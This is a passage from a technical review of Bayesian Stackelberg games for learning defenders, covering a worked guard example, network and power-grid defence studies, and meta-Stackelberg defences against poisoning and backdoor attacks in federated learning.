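A guard who updates also starts with x = 3/4. A short-sighted attacker, who thinks only about the current round, behaves as in the one-round game, so type A strikes target 1 and type B strikes target 2. The guard again loses 0.45 in the first round. It then knows the attacker's type, so in the second round it chooses x = 3/4 against A or x = 1/4 against B and loses 0.25 either way. Its total loss is 0.70, 22 per cent less than if it had repeated its policy. If every attacker behaved like this, Pan and colleagues' objection would be entirely justified.

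Now suppose the attacker knows that the guard will update. Type A compares two plans:

- If it strikes target 1 first, it gains 0.75. The guard keeps x at 3/4, so type A gains another 0.75, for a total of 1.5.
- If it strikes target 2 first, it also gains 0.75. The guard takes it for type B and lowers x to 1/4. Type A then strikes target 1 and gains 3 × 0.75, or 2.25, for a total of 3.

Type A doubles its gain by striking target 2 first. It loses nothing by pretending, because both targets are worth the same to it when x = 3/4. If the guard used x = 0.74 to break the tie, type A would give up only 0.04 to gain about 1.5. Type B has no reason to pretend, since it gets 3 by striking target 2 first and only 2.5 by striking target 1 first.

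Both types therefore strike target 2 in the first round and succeed with probability 0.75. In the second round, the guard uses x = 1/4 against both. Type A succeeds with probability 0.75 and type B with probability 0.25, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. The total loss over both rounds is 1.30, which is 44 per cent more than if the guard had ignored the first attack. The same kind of imitation defeated the learning defenders studied since 2019.

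### The best plan for two rounds

The guard can avoid this by committing in advance to how it will react. Let y₁ be the probability of covering target 1 in the second round after an attack on target 1, and y₂ the same probability after an attack on target 2. If type A strikes target 1 first and type B strikes target 2 first, the expected loss over both rounds is

0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x + 0.6(1 − y₁) + 0.4y₂

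Each type must be willing to behave this way. Type A gets 3(1 − x) + 3(1 − y₁) by striking target 1 first and x + 3(1 − y₂) by striking target 2 first. Type B gets 3x + 3y₂ by striking target 2 first and (1 − x) + 3y₁ by striking target 1 first. The two conditions simplify to:

- Type A: 3(y₁ − y₂) ≤ 3 − 4x
- Type B: 3(y₁ − y₂) ≤ 4x − 1

The difference y₁ − y₂ measures how strongly the guard reacts to the first attack. A stronger reaction makes pretending more profitable for both types, so each condition sets an upper limit on the difference. As x rises, the limit for type A falls and the limit for type B rises. The limits meet at x = 1/2, where the difference can be as large as 1/3.

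Since type A is more likely, the guard should make y₁ as high as it can without driving type A to target 2 in the second round. This gives y₁ = 3/4 and y₂ = 3/4 − 1/3 = 5/12. Raising x above 1/2 would reduce the first-round loss by 0.2 per unit of x, but the guard would have to react less, which would increase the second-round loss by 0.53 per unit. Lowering x would increase the loss in both rounds. If both types strike the same target in the first round, the guard loses at least 0.95, so the best plan is x = 1/2, followed by y₁ = 3/4 or y₂ = 5/12. Its expected loss is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 5/12 = 49/60.

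Under this plan, both types are indifferent between the two targets in the first round, but the guard can easily break the tie. With x = 1/2 in the first round and 0.74 or 0.43 in the second, each type strictly prefers the intended target in both rounds, and the expected loss is still only 0.828.

The plan is time-inconsistent. After an attack on target 2, the guard knows that it faces type B and would prefer x = 1/4 to the promised 5/12. If type A expected the guard to switch to 1/4, it would strike target 2 first and gain 2.75 instead of 2.25, so the plan works only as a binding commitment.

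The guard chooses the whole plan ex ante, using only the prior, and still benefits from what the first attack reveals. The plan is a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium of the two-round game if the guard can commit to a history-dependent policy. Pan and colleagues are right that repeating x = 3/4 wastes information, but it does so because it ignores history. Deciding in advance makes the information usable. Without commitment, type A would hide its type, and a guard who updates may do worse than one who learns nothing.

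### Beliefs without a binding plan

The guard who loses 1.30 is fooled by type A's pretence. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the guard would know how often type A pretends and interpret each attack accordingly, but it would still lose more than a guard who repeats x = 3/4. If neither side can commit, they in effect choose at the same time in every round. The guard then loses 0.5 in each round, as it did against an attacker who could not see its policy, so its total loss is 1.00 whatever it has learned.

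Vasal (2020), in *Stochastic Stackelberg games*, studied an intermediate case. In each round, the defender commits to its probabilities for that round and the attacker responds to them. But the defender's policy must be optimal after every possible history, so the defender cannot bind itself to a later action that it would then regret. Vasal called the result a perfect Stackelberg equilibrium. In his model, both players may have private types, which may change during the game.

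His algorithm uses the belief as a summary of the past:

1. For the last round, it finds the best commitment and each type's response for every possible belief. It records what each belief is worth to the players.
2. For the round before, it does the same but adds the worth of the belief that each action would lead to. The new belief depends on how the defender expects each type to behave, so the algorithm has to find responses that match those expectations.
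3. It repeats the second step until it reaches the first round.
4. During play, the defender starts from the prior, looks up the policy for its current belief, and updates the belief after each move.

The attacker anticipates the updating, because the second step includes the effect of its action on the next belief.

The main benefit is speed. With two actions per player, there are 262,144 possible histories before the tenth round, and a general strategy needs an instruction for each. The number of possible strategies grows double exponentially with the number of rounds, while the work in Vasal's algorithm grows linearly. Each round still requires a solution for every possible belief, and because beliefs can take any value between 0 and 1, a computer can cover only some of them. Vasal also does not guarantee that every equation has a solution.

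Vasal tested the algorithm on a repeated game with two attacker types, one of which has the payoffs of the two-by-two game that opens the 2008 paper on DOBSS. The equilibrium strategies were pure and switched from one action to another at certain beliefs. He did not report how much better a defender would do than one with a fixed policy.

In the guard example, the guard loses at least 0.95 in this kind of equilibrium. If the two types struck different targets first, the guard would know the type and use 3/4 or 1/4 in the second round, a difference of 1/2. By the two conditions above, type A would reveal itself only if x were at most 3/8, and type B only if x were at least 5/8. Both cannot hold, so at least one type would pretend to be the other.

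In the guard's best equilibrium, type A strikes target 2 first two times in three. After an attack on target 2, the types are equally likely and every x between 1/4 and 3/4 is equally good for the guard, so it can use the same probabilities as in the best plan, 1/2 and then 3/4 or 5/12. It loses 0.95 instead of 0.82 because type A now usually hides its type. If type A always revealed its type, the guard would switch from 5/12 to 1/4, and type A would start hiding it again.

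### Intruders who stay for months

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats*, use perfect Bayesian equilibrium to model intruders who hide in a network for a long time. They cite an estimate that US companies took an average of 197 days to detect a data breach in 2018. In their main example, the intruder gets in through a phishing email, gains more privileges, and tampers with sensor readings in a simulated chemical plant.

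The defender doesn't know whether a user is an intruder or a legitimate employee, and acting on a wrong belief can harm innocent users, for example by blocking an employee who is working from home. The user also doesn't know whether the defender is sophisticated or primitive, so both sides update their beliefs as they watch each other.

To limit memory use, Huang and Zhu base the beliefs on the current state instead of the full list of past actions. This loses some information when different actions lead to the same state. Computing the equilibrium is difficult because each player's policy must be computed backwards from the last stage, while beliefs develop forwards from the first. They solve this with an iterative algorithm that combines the two calculations.

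Both players anticipate the updating, and neither commits to a policy in advance. In the chemical-plant example, a defender who learns makes the intruder more cautious, which reduces the damage. In the guard example, by contrast, type A can hide its type without giving anything up and then do more harm. The value of updating therefore depends partly on what an attacker must give up to hide. Because Huang and Zhu's defender cannot commit, the chemical-plant example does not show how much a binding plan would add. It does suggest that waiting is dangerous, since a defence that begins at the last stage is usually too late against a well-prepared intruder.

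### A five-stage network defence

Two studies from 2026 combined a Stackelberg commitment with a belief that changes during play. Shen, He and Zhang, in *Simulation-Informed Bayesian Stackelberg Defense for Multi-Stage Cyber Attacks*, modelled a five-stage attack on a company network, with five actions for each player at every stage. What appears to be an earlier version, *Stackelberg Game Optimization for Proactive Cyber Defense Based on Attack Behavior Simulation* (2026), describes defender actions that range from passive monitoring to full isolation. It includes three attacker types: an opportunist who relies on automated scans, a human team that wants specific assets, and a patient state-backed intruder.

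The defender simulates attacks on a copy of the network to estimate how likely each attacker type is to take each action. It then solves a linear program for each of the 125 response profiles to find the best mixed strategy for its current belief, and commits to that strategy. After observing the attacker's action, the defender updates its belief, weighting the new evidence according to its confidence in the simulation's predictions.

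Shen and colleagues compared this defender with one who kept the original prior, using 30 paired trials on a simulated network of ten machines:

| | Fixed prior | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff before simulation costs | 2.141 | 2.197 |
| Attacker's success rate | 0.691 | 0.686 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the payoff rose by only 0.056, or 2.6 per cent. Deducting 0.08 for the simulations left the defender slightly worse off than with a fixed prior. The defender also did not do significantly better than one who updated the belief using rough, ready-made estimates of each type's behaviour. Such estimates might therefore provide most of the benefit without the simulations.

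Computing a strategy took about 0.39 seconds whether the network had 10 machines or 100. But the time grew rapidly with the number of response profiles, as expected from the theory of Bayesian Stackelberg games.

The earlier version reports a much larger advantage, with a payoff of 2.90 against 2.67 for a Nash equilibrium. But its payoff formula includes a bonus for accurate simulations, which the Nash defender could not earn. Without the bonus, the payoff of 2.90 would have been 2.42.

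In the earlier version, each attacker type chooses the best action against the defender's current strategy and ignores what that action will reveal. The later version apparently does the same. Updating reduced the guard's loss from 0.90 to 0.70 under these conditions, so the small gain in the network is not due to attackers hiding their types.

### Virtual power plants

*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) is about an operator who manages many small energy sources, such as rooftop solar panels, as if they were one power plant. An attacker might falsify voltage readings, change the commands sent to the devices, or block data. To detect tampering, the operator secretly makes small changes to the output of some devices and checks whether the expected voltage changes appear at others. Larger changes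 are easier to detect but put more strain on the equipment.

The operator keeps a belief about the attacker's method, aggressiveness, stealth and timing, and updates it from the detector's results. In each episode, the operator solves a Stackelberg game using its current belief to get a recommended set of changes. A reinforcement learning agent receives this recommendation and makes the final choice, with a penalty for departing from it.

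Algikar and colleagues tested the method on simulated power networks with 13 and 123 connection points, which contained 7 and 62 controllable devices. The attack method changed during each episode, and the defender had to identify it. They used two standard learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO, with and without guidance from the game. They also tested random changes of limited size. The table gives average scores over ten runs, where 1 means that the defender identified every attack correctly:

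| Network | What changed during the test | TD3 with guidance | TD3 alone | PPO with guidance | PPO alone | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 points | attacker's behaviour | 0.650 | 0.571 | 0.572 | 0.625 | 0.606 |
| 13 points | network connections | 0.699 | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| 13 points | both | 0.714 | 0.620 | 0.591 | 0.670 | 0.660 |
| 123 points | attacker's behaviour | 0.696 | 0.513 | 0.649 | 0.664 | 0.502 |
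| 123 points | network connections | 0.717 | 0.520 | 0.586 | 0.630 | 0.498 |
| 123 points | both | 0.717 | 0.520 | 0.587 | 0.632 | 0.517 |

In all six tests, guidance improved TD3 and made PPO worse. This does not support Algikar and colleagues' conclusion that the guided methods consistently beat both algorithms on their own. Guided TD3 had the highest average in every test, but on the smaller network it beat random changes by only 0.03 to 0.05, while scores typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 between runs. Its lead on the larger network was about 0.2, which is more convincing.

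The tests did not include a Stackelberg defender with a fixed prior, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from updating the belief. The guided TD3 agent also made larger changes than TD3 alone, which would make tampering easier to detect even if the belief were wrong.

Algikar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the operator loses by not knowing the attacker's profile:

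expected payoff gap ≤ K · √v + L²/λ

The total variance of the belief is v, and λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the recommendation. K and L measure how sensitive the payoffs are to the attacker's profile and to the operator's changes. The limit falls as the operator becomes more certain. However, the proof treats the true profile as a random draw from the operator's belief, so it assumes the belief is well founded. A deceptive attacker could make the operator confident in the wrong profile, so v would be small even though the real loss was large.

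The simulations did not test this kind of deception. The attacker changes its behaviour over time in some tests, and in the model it can react to the detector's results from the previous episode. But it does not plan its attacks to influence the operator's later beliefs, as type A does when it strikes target 2 first.

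## From 2023: committing to a way of adapting

The guard who meets the same attacker twice does best by deciding in advance how to react to the first attack. In federated learning, nobody could write out a reaction to every possible history, so Pan and colleagues proposed that the server commit to a starting policy and a rule for adjusting it as evidence comes in. They called this solution concept the meta-Stackelberg equilibrium. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) described the first experiments, and *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) added more theory and tests. The same six researchers wrote all three papers.

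### Harmful updates and the settings that stop them

Federated learning suits data that people would rather keep private, such as the messages they type on their phones. The server usually averages the devices' updates, so a few malicious devices can shift the shared model by sending unusually large or carefully chosen updates. The server cannot check an update against the data used to compute it.

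To defend against attacks, a server can cap the size of each update or ignore the most extreme values for each parameter. After training, it can remove or restrain neurons that seem to respond to a backdoor trigger. Each defence has a setting that is hard to choose. When Li and colleagues tightened the cap from 0.2 to 0.05 during one backdoor attack, the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100 to 44 per cent, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 63 to 36 per cent. Defences can also interfere with one another when several attacks happen at once.

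A learned policy can choose these settings afresh in every round. To train one, Li and colleagues used the Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game, with the following parts:

| Part of the game | Meaning in federated learning |
|---|---|
| State | the current shared model |
| Defender's action | how the server combines the updates and cleans the model |
| Attacker's action | the updates that all the malicious devices send |
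| Type | each malicious device's aim, method and settings, such as its backdoor trigger |
| Defender's payoff | the model's average error after cleaning, with a minus sign |
| Attacker's payoff | how well the malicious devices achieve their joint aim |

The server scores a cleaned copy of the model in every round but sends this copy out only at the end of training or when a device leaves. The cleaning therefore does not disturb the training.

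To make the problem manageable, the researchers reduced the state to the network's last two hidden layers and the server's action to three numbers: the cap on update size, the share of extreme values to ignore, and the strength of the cleaning.

### Adding an adjustment to the equilibrium

In the notation used for the basic definition, the two equilibria compare as follows:

Ordinary: choose x to maximise Σθ p(θ) · U(x, b(θ), θ), where b(θ) is the attacker policy b that maximises V(x, b, θ)

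Meta: choose x to maximise Σθ p(θ) · E[U(A(x, h), b(θ), θ)], where b(θ) is the attacker policy b that maximises E[V(A(x, h), b, θ)]

- x is the defender's policy in the ordinary equilibrium and its starting policy in the meta-equilibrium.
- h is a record of play between the starting policy and the attacker's policy.
- A(x, h) is the policy the defender uses after seeing that record.
- E means the average over the records that could arise.

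In the 2023 definition, the defender chooses the adjustment rule A as well as the starting policy. A search through all possible rules would be impractical, so the researchers fixed the rule in advance:

A(x, h) = x + η · g(h)

Here g(h) is the gradient, estimated from the record. It is the direction in which a small change to the policy would have raised the defender's payoff fastest. The step size η (eta) determines how far the policy moves. The defender can also take several such steps, or could replace the rule with a neural network that has a memory.

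The guard with two targets can use the same rule. Suppose it starts at x = 1/2 with a step size of 1/4. The expected loss from an attack on target 1 is 1 − x, which falls by one unit for every unit of extra cover, so the guard moves up to 3/4 after such an attack. An attack on target 2 would move it down to 1/4 instead. The guard never calculates the probability of either type. The method's main practical attraction is that the server likewise avoids the integrals that make Bayes' rule unusable for a neural network.

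The defender still chooses everything in advance, as in the guard's best plan for two rounds. In that sense, the meta-equilibrium is close to a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium in which the defender may choose only history-dependent policies of one convenient form. One difference is that its definition includes only the payoff after the adjustment, not the defender's losses while gathering evidence.

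### Training the starting policy

The server trains in a simulation before it meets a real attacker. Li and colleagues simulated 10 devices in place of the real system's 100. They started from 100 or 200 real images and used a generative model to produce as many similar ones as they needed. The training algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a batch of attack types from the prior. The experiments used batches of ten.
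2. For each type, it lets the server play its starting policy against that type's current attack, and adjusts the policy by a gradient step.
3. It holds the adjusted policy fixed and trains the attacker against it, also by gradient steps.
4. It measures how the defender's payoff against the newly trained attacker would change with a small change in the server's policy.
5. It averages these measurements over the batch and moves the starting policy in the direction that raises the average payoff.

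The experiments ran 100 of these iterations. Calculating the change in step 4 exactly requires second derivatives, because changing the starting policy also changes the adjustment. Estimating these derivatives takes a lot of computation, so the experiments used Reptile, an existing shortcut that measures the slope at the adjusted policy and ignores how the starting policy affects the adjustment.

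A simpler version, meta-RL, leaves out step 3 and trains only against attacks that follow a fixed procedure. The full version, meta-SG, trains against attackers that learn.

When real training begins, the server plays the starting policy and adjusts it for the first 50 or 100 rounds. It cannot observe its true payoff without the devices' data, so it estimates the payoff on its generated images. In some tests it also reconstructed images from the devices' updates. This is in tension with federated learning's purpose of keeping the devices' data private, although the researchers blurred the images.

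### What the theory guarantees

Li and colleagues proved that the version with second derivatives reaches an approximate "first-order" equilibrium, where no small change to either side's policy would raise that side's payoff at a rate of more than ε. The algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, with about 1/ε⁴ simulated games per sample. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many iterations and sixteen times as many games per sample, or roughly 64 times as much simulation.

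A first-order equilibrium is weaker than a meta-equilibrium, which may not exist. The first-order test covers only small changes, so the defender might do much better with a very different policy.

The proof also needs strong assumptions, including that the payoffs are strictly opposed, so that the defender's payoff always equals a negative multiple of the attacker's plus a constant. This fits an attacker who only wants to make the model worse, but it fits backdoor attacks poorly because a backdoor attacker, like the server, usually wants the model to stay accurate on ordinary inputs. Pan and colleagues wrote that backdoor attacks also meet the condition, but the 2024 paper makes the claim only for untargeted attacks.

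Another assumption, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, requires a payoff to have a steep slope wherever it is far below its maximum, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a mediocre attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for this condition here, and rely on earlier experiments that seemed to support it.

As printed, the two assumptions also conflict. The condition applies to both players' payoffs as the attacker's policy varies. At the attacker's best policy, the slope of its payoff is zero. With strictly opposed payoffs, the slope of the defender's payoff is also zero, so the condition implies that the same attack is best for the defender. An attack can be best for both players only if every attack does equal harm. The researchers probably meant the condition for the defender to refer to its lowest payoff, which would remove the conflict.

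A further result concerns attacks that were missing from the simulation. For m simulated attacks and one new one, all with fixed policies, the defender's payoff against the new attack differs from its average payoff in the simulation by at most

(2ηG²/m) · Σi D(new, i) + [(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ)] · D(new, average)

Here G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, γ is the discount factor and H is the number of rounds. D is the total variation distance between the sequences of moves that two attacks produce. It is 0 if the two attacks behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same sequence.

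According to the bound, a defence should carry over to similar attacks, but over many rounds even similar attacks count as far apart. Suppose the new attack has a 5 per cent chance in each round of making a move that none of the simulated attacks ever makes. After 200 rounds the distance is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 0.9999. With γ = 0.99, the second term is then about 87, which is the largest total payoff possible if the payoff in each round is at most 1. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for training runs of realistic length, and the case for the method rests on its experiments.

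### Results against fixed attacks

The experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes). The server picked 10 of the 100 devices in each round. Five devices carried out backdoor attacks, or 20 if the attack split its trigger among several devices. Untargeted attacks came from 10 devices according to the main text and 20 according to an appendix.

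The largest comparison tested meta-RL on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on ordinary images, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. With no attack, the success rate is normally about 10 per cent because there are ten classes.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | ClipMed | FLTrust + NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71 / 10 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 11 | 53 / 12 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
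| IPM (untargeted) | 14 / 3 | 65 / 12 | 68 / 11 | 52 / 12 | 67 / 10 | 69 / 6 |
| LMP (untargeted) | 11 / 12 | 62 / 10 | 71 / 10 | 51 / 12 | 71 / 10 | 71 / 4 |
| BFL (backdoor) | 71 / 100 | 70 / 100 | 71 / 100 | 52 / 53 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 1 |
| DBA (split backdoor) | 70 / 78 | 69 / 77 | 70 / 80 | 49 / 63 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
| IPM and BFL | 31 / 82 | 64 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 51 / 58 | 68 / 3 | 69 / 0 |
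| LMP and DBA | 11 / 18 | 64 / 73 | 70 / 76 | 48 / 63 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

The trimmed mean discards extreme values, FLTrust compares updates with a small trusted data set, and ClipMed caps the size of updates and takes their median. NeuroClip limits neuron activations after training.

Meta-RL was only slightly better than FLTrust with NeuroClip against the first three attacks. It was clearly better against the split backdoor, whether alone or combined with an untargeted attack. No other defence kept the backdoor's success rate below 50 per cent in either case, except plain averaging against the combined attack, and by then that attack had ruined the model.

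The test favoured meta-RL, which had trained on all four individual attacks, so only the combinations were new to it. The random seeds were fixed, and the table includes no measure of variation between runs. More importantly for the Stackelberg question, none of these attackers responds to the defence.

### Results against attackers that learn

Li and colleagues tested the full method, meta-SG, against untargeted attackers that use reinforcement learning. It adapted quickly on both image collections, while meta-RL adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. In their technical report, meta-SG reached an accuracy of about 90 per cent on MNIST and 70 per cent on CIFAR-10, close to what plain averaging achieves without any attack. Training against attackers that learn therefore seems to matter a great deal when real attackers learn too. However, in the 2023 tests, meta-SG was up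 to 5 percentage points less accurate than meta-RL against fixed attacks outside its training set.

On MNIST, Meta-SG reached 87 per cent accuracy against each of two learning or adaptive attacks that were not in its simulation. One of them was a restricted version of the attack it had trained on, so it was a fairly easy test of how Meta-SG handles unfamiliar attacks.

On MNIST, it cut a learning backdoor attacker's success rate to 21 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under CRFL, a defence that combines a cap on updates with random noise. CRFL did marginally better against the split backdoor, holding the attack's success rate to 22 per cent compared with 23.

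The results were worst when the server didn't know either the backdoor's trigger or its target label. If it knew the target label but not the trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time on CIFAR-10 at the end of training. The simulation had included many generated triggers, but the real one was different. If the server knew the trigger but not the target label, the results were unstable, because the policy sometimes defended the wrong label even after adjusting. In that case the server misjudged the attacker's type, although the attacker was not trying to mislead it.

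In a further test, the server reconstructed images and possible triggers from what it received during training. This made the defence more stable and reduced the effect of the unknown trigger by nearly 70 per cent. So part of the difficulty comes from the quality of the server's evidence, which a better equilibrium concept cannot improve.

### Does adjusting beat a fixed policy?

The natural test of Pan and colleagues' objection would compare the meta-equilibrium with the best fixed policy for the same prior, but the researchers did not run that comparison. The nearest test is in the appendix to the 2024 paper, where Li and colleagues removed each stage of the method in turn, under the untargeted attack IPM:

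| Server's method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained starting policy, no adjustment | 61% | 13% |
| Random starting policy, with adjustment | 41% | 38% |
| Trained starting policy, with adjustment | 90% | 69% |

The last row comes from other tables in the same paper and gives the figure for meta-SG first, then meta-RL. This method needs both stages.

The table is weaker evidence against the ordinary equilibrium, because the algorithm trains its starting policy to do well after an adjustment, and that policy may do badly without one. A policy trained for use without adjustment could have done much better than 61 or 13 per cent.

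Li and colleagues also attribute the poor results without adjustment to differences between the simulation and the real system. Adjustment can correct for these differences even when the server is certain of the attacker's type. To isolate the value of learning the type, an experiment would have to give only one of two servers the type and let both adjust to the real system.

The quality of the simulation matters. With 100 real images to start from, meta-SG reached 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST under the same attack. With 20, which included no examples of two of the ten digits, it reached only 69 per cent.

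### Disguise

An attacker who knows that the server will adjust has a reason to mislead it, as type A misled the guard by striking target 2 first. The definition of the meta-equilibrium partly allows for this, because the record h depends on the attacker's own policy, so a best response should account for how that policy affects the adjustment.

However, the attacker must use the same policy before and after the adjustment, so in the guard example type A could not strike target 2 first and target 1 afterwards. It could obscure the evidence only by randomising. With a start at x = 1/2 and a step of 1/4, it would strike target 1 with probability 5/8, which raises its gain after the adjustment from 0.75 to 1.03.

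The training algorithm leaves out even this possibility. In step 3, the attacker learns against a policy that the server has already adjusted, so the attacker cannot change the adjustment. The technical report by Li and colleagues describes the step the same way. The convergence proof then treats the attacker's gradient against this fixed policy as if it were the gradient of its full payoff. That would be correct only if the attacker's moves did not influence the server's adjustment, but disguise is worthwhile because they do.

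The guard example gives an idea of how large the loss could be. Suppose the guard starts at x = 1/2, adjusts once after the first attack, and adds up its losses from both rounds. "Honest" attackers strike their favourite target first.

| Step size | x in round 2 | Loss if attackers are honest | Loss if attackers anticipate the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/6 | 2/3 or 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
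| 1/4 | 3/4 or 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

A guard trained by the algorithm would prefer the step of 1/4, because the algorithm's simulated attackers never try to influence the adjustment. With this step, a type A attacker that strikes target 1 first gains 1.5 and then 0.75, for a total of 2.25. If it strikes target 2 first, it gains 0.5 and then 2.25, for a total of 2.75. Type B gains equally by striking target 1 first. Both types therefore mislead the guard, which loses 1.25 instead of the expected 0.75. The guard would have lost 0.90 by repeating the ordinary equilibrium policy of x = 3/4.

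With a step of 1/6, neither attacker type gains by pretending to be the other, and the defender's loss is 0.83, close to the 0.82 of the best possible plan. A small step commits the defender not to react fully to what the first attack reveals. Gradient adjustment can therefore still be part of a sound commitment if the defender chooses a step size that accounts for attackers disguising their type. A server that keeps taking steps gradually loses this protection, and the experiments used 100 steps.

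None of the experiments included an attacker who plans to mislead the adjustment. In the tests with learning attackers, Li and colleagues trained the attackers before the first round, against the server's starting policy. In the real system, the adjustment took up only the first tenth of the training (50 of 500 rounds for MNIST and 100 of 1,000 for CIFAR-10). An attacker who imitated another type for that long might give up little compared with what it could gain in the remaining rounds. By contrast, the general method in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* delays the defender's reaction until the last round, so that an attacker loses more by imitating another type than it can gain.

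The strong results against attackers that learn are therefore evidence that the server can cope with attackers who optimise against its policy, but they do not show how it would fare against one who optimises against its way of learning.

### Other approaches since 2024

Later work cites the method, including *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) and *Secure-CHG* (2026), a newer defence for federated learning. The method's own developers ran all the experiments described above.

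Some researchers have tried to learn about the devices instead of the attacker's type. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025), the server cannot directly observe whether a device is trustworthy, so it gathers evidence over many rounds and uses a learned policy to decide how much weight to give each device's updates. This requires something like the beliefs that Pan and colleagues considered impractical, but they are more manageable here because the server does not need a probability for every possible attack. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, which has only one decision-maker, so the malicious devices are part of the server's environment. The model therefore does not include an attacker who chooses to earn trust in order to abuse it later.

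*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) changes the payoffs instead. The server adds a lightweight check on the devices' contributions and sets incentives so that devices do better by being honest. In tests on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the model stayed accurate even when half the devices were malicious, while plain averaging failed completely. If honesty is each device's best response, the server has less need to work out who is attacking. The approach probably works better with participants who want a reward than with saboteurs who would accept a loss to do harm, and the paper leaves backdoor attacks to future work.
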